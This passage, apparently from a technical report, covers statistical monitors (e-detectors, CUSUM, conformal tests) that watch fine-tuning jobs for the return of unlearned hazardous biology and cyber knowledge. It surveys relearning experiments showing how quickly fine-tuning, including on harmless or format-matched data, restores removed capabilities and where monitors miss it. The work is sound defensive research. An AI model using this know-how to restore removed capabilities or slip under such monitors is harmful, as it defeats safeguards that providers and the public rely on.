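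*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares three ways to detect changes in a language model that grades other systems' output. On streams where nothing changed, an ordinary z-test repeated at every observation gave a false alarm 75% of the time. A calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms within its set limit but caught a real change in the grader only 8% of the time. Li's e-process caught a silent change of model version in all 60 runs.

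### A new bet at every checkpoint

A single e-process, like an SPRT without a lower threshold, reacts slowly after a long harmless period because the gambler has almost no money left to bet. Shin and colleagues solve this with an *e-detector*. In their main version, a new gambler arrives with £1 at every checkpoint, and the monitor tracks the gamblers' combined wealth M.

After t harmless checkpoints the gamblers have brought in £t between them, and on average they have no more than that. The formal definition extends this to every stopping rule τ:

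E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

Suppose the provider raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Since M is at least 1/α at the alarm, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, must also be at least 1/α. This proof does not assume that the answers are independent.

If L_t is the likelihood ratio of checkpoint t, the update is

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1).

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts test again. With the same threshold, it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM, which uses only the richest gambler's wealth. In the invented run of the worked example, M is 16 at checkpoint 6, 44 at checkpoint 7 and 1,039 at checkpoint 8. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm comes at checkpoint 8, one checkpoint earlier than with CUSUM.

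The gambler who started at checkpoint 6, the first checkpoint after the change, holds £875 of that £1,039. The richest gambler's starting checkpoint therefore also gives the provider an estimate of when the capability returned. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, complains that monitoring methods often conflate this time with the time of the alarm.

The definition also limits false alarms within a single job. Let τ be the time of the alarm or checkpoint 20, whichever comes first. Under the null hypothesis, the average wealth at τ is at most 20. Wealth is at least 1,000 whenever the alarm sounds, so the chance of a false alarm by checkpoint 20 is at most 20/1,000, or 2%. CUSUM has the same bound when answers are independent and the rate is fixed. The e-detector's bound also holds when the rate drifts and answers depend on one another, as long as the chance of a right answer,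 given the past, stays in the range the null hypothesis allows.

The average run length alone would not be enough, because it can be high even when many false alarms come early. Customers would not accept a test that stopped half of all harmless jobs at the first checkpoint and the rest at checkpoint 2,000, yet its average run length would be about 1,000.

### Allowing for harmless change

A limit of 30% would still make a violation of every harmless job that raised the score slightly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, deal with the equivalent problem in deployed models by adding a tolerance. They raise an alarm only when the data show that a model's error rate exceeds its original value by more than a chosen amount ε. For a removed capability, the same idea gives the null hypothesis

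accuracy at every checkpoint ≤ starting accuracy + ε,

where ε is the largest rise that harmless fine-tuning normally causes. The null has changed from "no change" to "no more change than harmless fine-tuning causes". Behavioral Shift Auditing, a method for comparing finished models, also uses a tolerance.

With ε = 0.03 the gambler bets against a limit of 0.33, so the guarantee of at least 1,000 checkpoints between false alarms still holds after a harmless rise to that level, but detection takes longer. The table gives the delays as ln 1,000 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per checkpoint, for a test designed for each recovery level.

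| Highest harmless accuracy | Delay if accuracy returns to 0.40 | Delay if accuracy returns to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.1 checkpoints | 0.8 |
| 0.33 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.35 | 12.8 | 1.5 |

Tolerating a rise of three points doubles the delay in detecting a partial return to 0.40, and tolerating five points quadruples it. The tolerance barely changes the delay for a return to 0.50. A provider whose harmless jobs vary by five points can therefore still detect large returns quickly, but in a 20-checkpoint job it would detect a return to 0.40 only if the return happened early or each checkpoint had many more questions.

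When the data may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for deployed models tests the average risk since monitoring began, which doesn't suit fine-tuning because earlier checkpoints can hide a recent jump. Suppose the accuracy is 0.30 for ten checkpoints and then jumps to 0.40, with a limit of 0.35. Even with perfect measurements, the average doesn't pass 0.35 until the eleventh checkpoint after the jump. They point out that starting a new copy of a sequential test at every time point turns it into a change detector. A provider needs this, and an e-detector already does it.

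### How many calibration runs?

A simple rule is to set ε to the largest rise seen in any of the confirmed harmless baseline runs. If these runs are a random sample of harmless jobs, 59 are enough for 95% confidence that ε covers at least 95% of such jobs, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. At the same confidence level, covering 99% of jobs takes 299 runs, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

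A limit that covers 99% of 10,000 harmless jobs can still leave 100 outside the null hypothesis, where the false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply. Raising the alarm threshold would do little to prevent false alarms from jobs that stay well above the limit.

The starting accuracy may be uncertain too. Podkopaev and Ramdas split the permitted error rate between misjudging the baseline and misjudging the current performance. If the provider allowed 2.5% for the baseline and measured it on the 1,273 biology questions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, would give a margin of 3.8 points, more than the whole tolerance of three. Sharper bounds exist, but the provider can also avoid this uncertainty by defining the baseline as Li does, as the average over one fixed set of items, which can be computed exactly. Its claims would then apply only to its own question bank, not to every question it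 might have asked.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, calibrate a different quantity, the rate at which harmless responses trigger a suspicious event. They use an upper confidence bound in place of the observed rate. If the bound fails with probability γ, and the e-process gives a false alarm with probability α when the bound holds, the total false-alarm probability is at most α + γ. They set both α and γ to 0.5% and calibrated on 125 responses. Such bounds are loose when the sample is small. For a single type of event that never occurred in 125 responses, the upper bound on its rate would still be 4.2% at 99.5% confidence.

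Their guarantee also requires future traffic to resemble the calibration traffic, with the same model, serving software and mix of prompts. In hosted fine-tuning, the base model, the unlearning method, the learning rate and the kind of data would have to match. Calibration on customer-service transcripts would be of little use for a customer who uploads cell-biology papers. Separate baselines for different kinds of job would help, though each would need its own calibration runs.

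An anytime-valid test lets the provider look at the results at any time, but it doesn't protect against a wrong null hypothesis. Suppose the limit is 0.33 and a harmless biology job raises the model's score to 0.36. With 0.40 as the design alternative, a gambler who bets against 0.33 multiplies their money by 2.6 per checkpoint on average. Ville's inequality no longer applies, and false alarms become much more common.

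### Asking the same questions again

If a test reuses the same 100 questions, it can count the same lucky answers again at every checkpoint, but fresh questions soon run out. Li instead draws questions at random from a fixed bank. Suppose the provider scores the whole bank before training and then, at every checkpoint, draws 100 questions with replacement. The chance that the model answers a drawn question correctly equals its current accuracy on the bank, whatever it has learned or forgotten. That remains true given all the earlier draws, so an e-process for the hypothesis that accuracy on the bank is at most 33% is valid even though questions recur.

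For multiple-choice questions, the provider may not need to sample, since a given checkpoint always picks the same answers apart from small numerical differences. Asking every question in the bank each time then removes the sampling noise. Any remaining change in the score reflects a change in the model, but it is hard to tell whether harmless training could have caused it.

If a full pass takes too much compute, the provider can use a paired comparison, which checks each answer against the model's answer to the same question before training, so that only changed results add noise. At an accuracy near 30%, the difference between scores on two separate sets of 100 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points. If the provider uses the same 100 questions both times and ten results change, about five in each direction, the standard error is 3.2 points. An unpaired comparison would need about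 four times as many questions to match that. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used paired comparisons of 500 to 700 questions to check whether training had changed which problems a model could solve, and could rule out an excess of changed labels larger than about 2–3 percentage points.

The model's true accuracy can still wander during harmless training. Suppose the correlation between scores is 0.5 at neighbouring checkpoints and halves with each further checkpoint of separation. Ten scores then carry about as much information about the average as four independent ones, so a CUSUM that treats all ten as independent will overstate the evidence. An e-detector with a tolerance can handle the wandering if it stays within that tolerance. Otherwise, the provider has to learn from past runs how far scores wander.

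### Conformal martingales

Conformal methods don't need a formula for the distribution of harmless scores. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts by ranking each new observation among calibration observations. The conformal p-value is the fraction of all the scores, including the new one, that are at least as extreme as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler can then bet that small p-values will come up too often. The gambler's wealth is a conformal test martingale, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm.

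Prinster and colleagues multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) at each step, where ε is now the direction of the bet and equals −1, 0 or 1. No single bet can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5. This limit is fine for a deployed model that sees thousands of cases, but with one p-value per checkpoint the gambler would need at least 18 checkpoints to reach 1,000. A bolder bet such as 0.5/√p also averages 1 under the null hypothesis, but it multiplies the wealth by 5 when p = 0.01, so five such checkpoints in a row are enough to pass 1,000.

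The greater difficulty is that the checkpoints of a run with harmless drift are not exchangeable, and Podkopaev and Ramdas object that standard conformal martingales raise an alarm at any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not. WATCH adapts to mild shifts by reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm when the reweighting can't account for the new observations. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory behind WATCH, which had left out a necessary assumption, and reported that the experiments were unaffected. For fine-tuning, a provider could perhaps give more weight to past jobs whose data resemble the customer's, but the guarantee would then depend on having the right weights.

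Whole runs are more plausibly exchangeable than checkpoints. Suppose the provider records the highest value that CUSUM reached in each of 99 harmless runs, and raises an alarm in a new run as soon as CUSUM exceeds all 99. If the new run is harmless and exchangeable with the others, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, averaged over possible calibration sets. Drift and correlation within a run don't invalidate this bound, because the calibration runs have them too. With this rule, n harmless runs guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1/(n + 1) per run, so guaranteeing a rate of 2% requires 49 harmless runs and guaranteeing 1 in 5,000 requires 4,999.

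### Likelihood ratios from a neural network

A provider might prefer to monitor hundreds of activations at once instead of a single accuracy figure, but nobody can write down their joint distribution. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (2022) instead trains a neural network to distinguish recent data from reference data. With a logistic loss, the expected loss is minimised by the log-likelihood ratio between the two. The method then scores recent data held back from training, subtracts the average score of reference data and a small constant, and feeds the result into the usual CUSUM recursion. The constant makes the sum tend to fall while nothing has changed.

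The choice of reference data matters most here. The data has to come from harmless fine-tuning runs, because if the reference is the original model, the network will learn to recognise fine-tuning of any kind and the provider will again be testing the wrong null hypothesis. A provider could also train the classifier in advance, on harmless runs and on runs where it deliberately restored the capability. That seems more practical than learning the difference during a 20-checkpoint job, though it may work less well if a real return looks different from the staged ones.

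The method assumes plentiful data from before the change, and its delay bound is looser than the one for exact likelihood ratios. The paper leaves average run length theory to future work. A provider who wants a guarantee against false alarms could apply the whole-run comparison described above to the learned score, since that comparison is valid for any score fixed in advance.

### Ten thousand jobs

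Suppose a provider runs 10,000 harmless jobs with 20 checkpoints each, or 200,000 checkpoints in all. The e-detector bound caps the expected number of false alarms at 200,000 divided by the threshold. Expected values add up whether or not the jobs are independent, so the bound holds even if many customers use similar data. The table also includes the case where the capability returns in ten further jobs and the monitor catches all ten.

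| Guaranteed average run length | False alarms, at most | First-order delay in the worked example | Share of alarms that are real, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.1 checkpoints | 5% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 5.1 | 83% |

Allowing for overshoot, a hundredfold reduction in false alarms raises the delay from about 3.8 checkpoints to about 5.8. That seems worthwhile, at least when the signal is this clear. With a tolerance of three points, the same reduction adds more than four checkpoints, because evidence builds up half as fast.

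A provider might prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported jobs that are harmless. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflicts with the usual measure of false alarms, the average run length. Any test with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm. If all the jobs are harmless, the first alarm is false, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, no matter how long the test ran beforehand.

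One solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. For a false discovery rate of 10% over at most 20 checkpoints, the provider sets α = 0.10/20 = 0.005. With 100 jobs running at once, the provider can report a single job only if its e-detector value reaches 100/0.005 = 20,000. It can report five jobs together if each reaches 4,000. The lower threshold would help when one cause affects several jobs, such as a dataset that many customers have downloaded.

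One job can also contain several streams. Li found that a monitor that pooled all topics missed a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, at every sampling budget tried, while a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic detected it. Suppose the 100 questions cover five subjects equally, and the capability returns in only one, where accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Overall accuracy rises to 0.36, and the pooled CUSUM takes about 11 checkpoints to raise an alarm. A separate CUSUM for that subject, designed for a rate of 0.60, takes about three, even after the provider raises its threshold to allow for the five tests.

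### What an alarm costs

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev proposed minimising the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay, as Halme and Koivunen recount. A version for the worked example needs three quantities: C_F, the cost of pausing a harmless job; C_D, the cost of each checkpoint of delay after a return; and π, the fraction of jobs in which the capability returns. With the bound on false alarms and the first-order delay, the cost per job is about

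20e^(−h) × C_F + π × C_D × h/2.26.

It is lowest when e^h = 45 × C_F / (π × C_D). If the capability returns in one job in 1,000, a threshold of 1,000 makes sense when a checkpoint of delay is as bad as 45 paused jobs. A threshold of 100,000 makes sense when a checkpoint of delay is less than half as bad as one paused job. Nobody has good figures for C_F and C_D, but the formula at least shows what ratio between them each threshold implies.

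The assumption that every checkpoint of delay does equal harm is doubtful here. Two checkpoints of delay may be harmless if the score is still low, but six may let it pass the provider's limit. Halme and Koivunen describe a CUSUM for delay penalties that grow by a factor β with each further observation, which adds ln β to the sum each time. With β = 1.5, the sum stops falling at an accuracy of 0.340 instead of 0.349, so the test becomes more sensitive to small rises and needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms as rare.

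A short job can also end before the alarm. If the capability is equally likely to return at each of the 20 checkpoints, a delay of 3.8 checkpoints means the test misses returns at roughly the last three, or 15% of all returns. A delay of 5.8 means it misses roughly 25%. An evaluation of the finished model would have to catch these.

Much of the conflict between speed and false alarms disappears if the first alarm triggers a second test instead of pausing the job. Suppose the provider lowers the threshold to 100, which cuts the first-order delay to 2.0 checkpoints. The 10,000 harmless jobs then produce at most 2,000 alarms on average. After each alarm, the provider runs the SPRT from the worked example on the current checkpoint, with fresh questions and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. About 20 harmless jobs are then paused and fully evaluated, compared with up to 200 for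 the single test with a threshold of 1,000. At 135 questions each, the extra tests use 270,000 questions, little more than 1% of the 20 million used by routine monitoring.

Li's monitor sends a small share of cases to an expensive grader at first and gradually raises the share as the evidence approaches the alarm threshold. The share depends only on past evidence, so the guarantee still holds. In Li's tests, this cost 21–28% as much as sending every case to the expensive grader, but detection was slower. For the faintest changes, the monitor did no better than one with a fixed budget of the same size.

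In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a model to label a large batch of samples at every step and correct its average error with a small set of true labels. The false-alarm guarantee holds however accurate the model's labels are, but it requires fresh samples in each round. The method could suit a provider monitoring free-form answers, with a language model grading all of them and a biologist grading a few.

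A second test helps only with errors that it doesn't share with the first. If the first score was high by luck, fresh questions will show it. But harmless training on biology papers would raise the score on fresh questions too, so they won't reveal that a baseline is wrong for the customer's kind of data. The full evaluation therefore has to measure something other than accuracy on more questions of the same kind.

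## Experiments on how fast removed capabilities return

Most of the worked examples so far assumed that a model's accuracy jumps to a new level and stays there. In relearning experiments, researchers measure how it changes in practice. They unlearn hazardous knowledge from a model, fine-tune it on related material and test it again, sometimes at several points during fine-tuning. These experiments did not use the scores to trigger an alarm, but the accuracy curves are the best available guide to how much time a monitor would have to detect a capability's return.

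### Recovery or fresh teaching

A score can rise during fine-tuning on hazardous material because unlearning hid the knowledge without erasing it or because the new data taught it again, and the two causes are easy to confuse. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested them on 255 others. A run could stop early once accuracy passed 60%. The original model scored 51% before unlearning, so a run that passed 60% had gained more accuracy than unlearning removed.

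Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate recovery from teaching, which they call retraining on T:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another.
2. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V.
3. Unlearn both parts.
4. Fine-tune the model on T and test it on V.

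If unlearning had erased the facts, training on T would be no help with V. A large rise on V must therefore come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger define full removal as

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer to a question and I is mutual information. In other words, inspecting the unlearned weights would give no clue to whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

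Their main tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They measured a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining).

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format helps both. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested that left general accuracy nearly intact. To check that training on T doesn't teach V, a control experiment retrained a model on randomly generated birthdays it had never seen. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

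A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Deeb and Roger point out, training on some facts might not uncover the others if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model. The design also needs facts to be independent of one another, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

A provider would want to stop the run in either case, but recovery brings back facts that the customer never supplied, so inspecting the customer's data cannot establish an upper limit on what the model may regain.

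### The shape of a fast return

Deeb and Roger report the best score from six passes through T, which shows how much of the capability returned but not when. Das and Roy fine-tuned unlearned models on 100 examples from the biology domain for 100 steps and took measurements during training. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, which was 64.8% before unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
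|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the hazardous text. Gradient difference adds a term that protects ordinary knowledge. LOCUS, Das and Roy's own method, finds the parts of the model that the capability depends on and edits only those.

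After removal by gradient ascent, the model regained half of its lost accuracy in 10 fine-tuning steps and 85% in 25. The remaining gap roughly halved every 10 steps, so accuracy rose fastest at the start, when a monitor has the least data. After removal by LOCUS, the model took about 50 steps to regain half of its lost accuracy.

Das and Roy's error bars, one or two points wide, cover only the variation between training runs. Their test split holds a fifth of the biology questions, about 255, which adds a margin of around six points to any single score, though less to a rise measured on the same questions. In describing this experiment, Das and Roy don't say whether the 100 training examples overlapped with the test questions, and they report no equivalent of the birthday check, so some of the rise could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

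Other experiments found returns of similar size. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B after unlearning with NPO, another common method. The model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the relearning data, and reached 63% with 60 relearning examples. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on T after unlearning with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. Accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Because these questions were held out, the retraining is unlikely to have taught the model the answers afresh.

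Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because step size varies. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* describes unlearning methods that delayed the return of a removed capability, but only at low learning rates. Models did not recover the capability within 510 steps at the lowest rates, but none of the methods prevented recovery at suitable higher rates. A provider that lets customers choose the learning rate therefore can't set a single checkpoint interval, in steps, that suits every job.

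A model's score on hazardous questions can also rise because fine-tuning repairs general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, about the level of guessing. Relearning raised its score on hazardous questions by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%. A monitor that tracked only the hazardous questions would have wrongly flagged this partial repair as a targeted return.

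### Why the return can be quick

The most likely explanation for this fast return is still that unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that measuring accuracy at a single point in training can't distinguish the two. Das and Roy used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. In the original Qwen3-8B, the probes reached more than 76% accuracy in the late layers. After gradient ascent, they still reached about 67% in the middle layers, although the model answered only 38.9% of questions correctly. Most of the information was still in the model, so fine-tuning had little to teach it beyond how to use that information in its answers.

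After LOCUS, probe accuracy fell to about 31.5%, close to chance, and the capability returned more slowly. But the model still regained three quarters of its lost accuracy within 100 steps, so a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger give a similar warning about RMU, after which probes fail to find the knowledge but jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can still extract it.

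Xiao and colleagues offer a more mathematical account. A model's activations vary in thousands of directions, but a few dominant ones account for most of the variation. In their experiments, unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Using a linear approximation of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

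recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose a dominant direction is 90% restored after 10 steps. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would be only 2% restored by then, and would need 1,000 steps to reach 90%. Das and Roy's gradient-ascent curve has roughly this exponential shape, though accuracy is not the quantity in the formula, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

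Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar diagnosis by comparing the weight changes from an attacker's fine-tuning with those from standard unlearning methods. They measured the part of each change that lay in the leading directions of the hazardous text. The top 50 directions accounted for 34% of that part in the attacker's fine-tuning and 33–41% in unlearning. When they translated these directions into words, they found general terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and very common words such as "the". Unlearning had altered parts of the model that are also used for ordinary text, which may be why ordinary text can sometimes restore the removed capability.

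Psychologists have long known a similar effect in people called savings, which *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) defines as faster reacquisition after apparent forgetting. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) found savings in speech-recognition models trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. In one test, accuracy in the first language fell to 25.9%, about what a model achieves when it gets the wrong audio (25.4%). Yet such models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model without that history removed much of the advantage.

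A saving of 14% is small compared with the returns in the table above. Thousands of steps on a new language may erode old knowledge more thoroughly than a short unlearning run does, though speech recognition is a very different task. Measuring savings also requires a comparison model that never had the knowledge. For hazardous biology, the closest thing is a model trained on filtered data.

### Slower returns

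If unlearning fails because it changes the dominant directions, a developer could try changing the minor ones instead. Xiao and colleagues did this by removing the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Adding this technique to RMU alone made almost no difference, and cybersecurity accuracy still rose to 53.9% after retraining on T. The best result came from combining it with a different unlearning loss and an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. Retraining then raised accuracy from 25.9% to only 31.6%. A rise of less than six points is much harder for a monitor to detect than one of 26, but it leaves the model far below its original 57.6%.

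RepSelect suppresses the dominant components of the weight gradients before updating the model. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models and five datasets. They tried to restore the removed capabilities by training for ten passes on examples separate from the test set, and recorded the highest probability that each model gave to the right answer at any point, a more sensitive measure than accuracy. RepSelect reduced this probability from the original model's level 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five standard methods did.

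That range is weaker evidence about speed than it might seem. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. For Llama-3.1-8B on biology, only RepSelect achieved meaningful unlearning within that limit, so the standard methods had little unlearning for the attack to reverse. The comparison is cleaner on their animal abuse dataset, because the standard methods matched RepSelect before the attack. The attack then removed all of the standard methods' effect.

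A model trained on filtered data has to learn the removed material for the first time during fine-tuning. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps of this, which amounted to two passes through WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, or 305 million tokens, with 16 text sequences per step. They report that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer. They also say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the bottleneck may be good data, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

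A slow return gives a monitor more time, but in these models the signal is also smaller. On the 868 questions that are hard to answer by guessing, the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 43.2% for the same model trained on unfiltered data. A complete return would raise the score by about nine points, whereas Das and Roy's gradient-ascent model had 26 points to regain. With 100 questions per checkpoint, a full nine-point rise yields about a ninth as much evidence per checkpoint as the 26-point rise. The provider would need more questions per checkpoint or more checkpoints, and over thousands of steps it would have time for both. The greater risk is that the provider mistakes a slow rise of a few points for harmless drift.

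### Returns that nobody intended

The experiments above used training data from the hazardous subject or close to it, but a customer with no interest in that subject can also trigger a return. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on general background text based on public articles, which they had checked for direct answers to the test questions and found none. A language model graded the answers to 70 open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, close to the original model's score. According to a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, these runs used at most 15 distinct examples and eight steps.

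Hu and colleagues studied the mechanism with a harmless toy example. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on fragments that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The table gives the share of test prompts for which the model produced the pair again.

| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once in the original lists | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
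|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Training on half of a removed association restored the other half sooner when the original association was stronger. The return was also abrupt. In the strongest case, it rose from 8% at step 7 to 100% at step 17, so measuring only at those steps would have given little warning before the return was complete.

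Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the conclusion these results suggest, that data on a related topic is the main danger. In an earlier benchmark, text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of it, but the sets of text differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the difference disappeared. In one test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

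They then compared the effects of topic and sentence structure on relearning. Their test used 200 fictitious authors, ten of whom Llama-2-7b-chat had to forget. One relearning set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, using the same kind of sentence as the test questions. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one case, the first set restored none after many steps, while the second restored names after only a few.

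If this holds for hazardous knowledge, screening a customer's data for biology will miss some of the risk, because harmless questions and answers in the right format could be enough to restore that knowledge. Evidence that it does is still thin. The model had learned the facts about fictitious authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts can behave quite differently from knowledge learned in pretraining. With two of their three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35% for invented birthdays and at least 88% for pretraining knowledge.

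*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on text from or related to one WMDP domain also brought back forgotten knowledge in another. A provider should therefore test the model on every removed subject during every fine-tuning job, even when the customer's data concerns only one of them or none.

### How often to measure

If a removed capability returns in 25 steps, a monitor that measures every 10 steps makes only two measurements in that time, or three counting the one before training. If the return takes 10,000 steps, it makes 1,000. In Hu and colleagues' eight-step runs, it would make none until training had finished.

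Even two looks may come too late. After gradient ascent, Das and Roy's model passed 50% accuracy at about step 8; after LOCUS, at about step 45. The table below shows CUSUM applied to both curves, with values interpolated between the reported steps. The calculation assumes 100 questions per checkpoint, a baseline equal to the model's own starting score, a design alternative ten points higher and a threshold of ln 1000. Noise would move individual alarms earlier or later.

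| Steps between checkpoints | Alarm after gradient ascent | Alarm after LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | step 20, at 59% accuracy | step 50, at 51% |
| 5 | step 15, at 56% | step 45, at 50% |
| 2 | step 10, at 52% | step 34, at 47% |
| 1 | step 8, at 50% | step 30, at 46% |

With a limit of 50%, the provider would have almost no lead time on the gradient-ascent model even if it measured after every step. On the LOCUS model, measuring every two steps would give about 11 steps of lead time. A slower return helps the monitor more than frequent measurement does, so a developer who plans to monitor a model has an extra reason to choose a removal method that resists relearning.

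Frequent testing may require an acceptable amount of compute. If a question takes 150 tokens, 100 questions take 15,000. A training step in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment processed up to 32,768 tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as reading it. Testing after every step would then add about 15% to the job's compute. For jobs with much smaller steps, the tests could use more compute than the training, though the total would be small. Frequent testing also increases the risk of false alarms. In a 100-step job, going from 10 checkpoints to 100 raises the bound on the probability of a false alarm from 1% to 10%, unless the provider also raises the threshold.

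The curves rise fastest in the first steps because the researchers supplied the relearning data from the first step. In a customer's job, the relevant examples might all come near the end of the dataset, and the return would begin when training reached them. A provider that measured often at the start and rarely afterwards could then detect the return late. If the provider shuffles the data, the examples will be spread through the run and an early return becomes more likely, though it may also be slower.

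Recovery doesn't always last. Yoon and colleagues saw scores fluctuate and sometimes peak in the middle of a run. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, recovery declined after 40 steps. Testing only the finished model or widely spaced checkpoints could miss such a peak. A temporary return matters as much as a lasting one if customers can download intermediate checkpoints.

### From small open models to large hosted ones

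Nearly all of these results come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The largest model, in Sondej and colleagues' experiments, has 15.7 billion and uses 2.4 billion at a time. Hosted services fine-tune some models with a trillion or more. Size made little difference in Das and Roy's tests. Twenty-five steps after gradient ascent, models of about 4, 4 and 8 billion parameters had regained 82%, 86% and 85% of their lost accuracy. That twofold range is too narrow to predict what happens in models a hundred times larger. Larger models might relearn faster because they generally learn more from each example, or more slowly if developers with more resources remove the capability more thoroughly.

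The datasets are also unusual. Training on 100 examples from a single hazardous subject exposes the model to relevant material at every step, whereas a real job might mix the same 100 examples with 50,000 others. Dilution would probably slow the return, but none of these experiments measures by how much. They also don't show how often ordinary customer data causes a return, which a provider needs to know to estimate what share of its alarms will be real. To choose a checkpoint interval, the provider would have to deliberately cause returns in its own model, using the learning rates it allows and mixing hazardous examples into ordinary customer data in different proportions.

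## Experiments on which signal to monitor

A good signal tracks the hazard closely, has little noise at each checkpoint, takes few resources to measure, changes early when the capability returns, and stays stable during harmless fine-tuning. No published study appears to have compared the main candidates on the same fine-tuning run, so the ratings below combine results from separate studies with some arithmetic.

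| Signal | Closeness to the hazard | Noise | Cost | Earliness | Movement during harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Moderate | High with few questions | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Probability of the right answer | Moderate | Lower | Low | Early | Moderate |
| Loss on hazardous text | Weak | Very low | Low | Early | Probably large |
| Graded free-form answers | Strong | High | High | Probably late | Moderate |
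| Change in the weights | Weak | Very low | Low | Unknown | Probably large |
| Gradient agreement | Weak | High | Moderate | One step ahead | Probably large |

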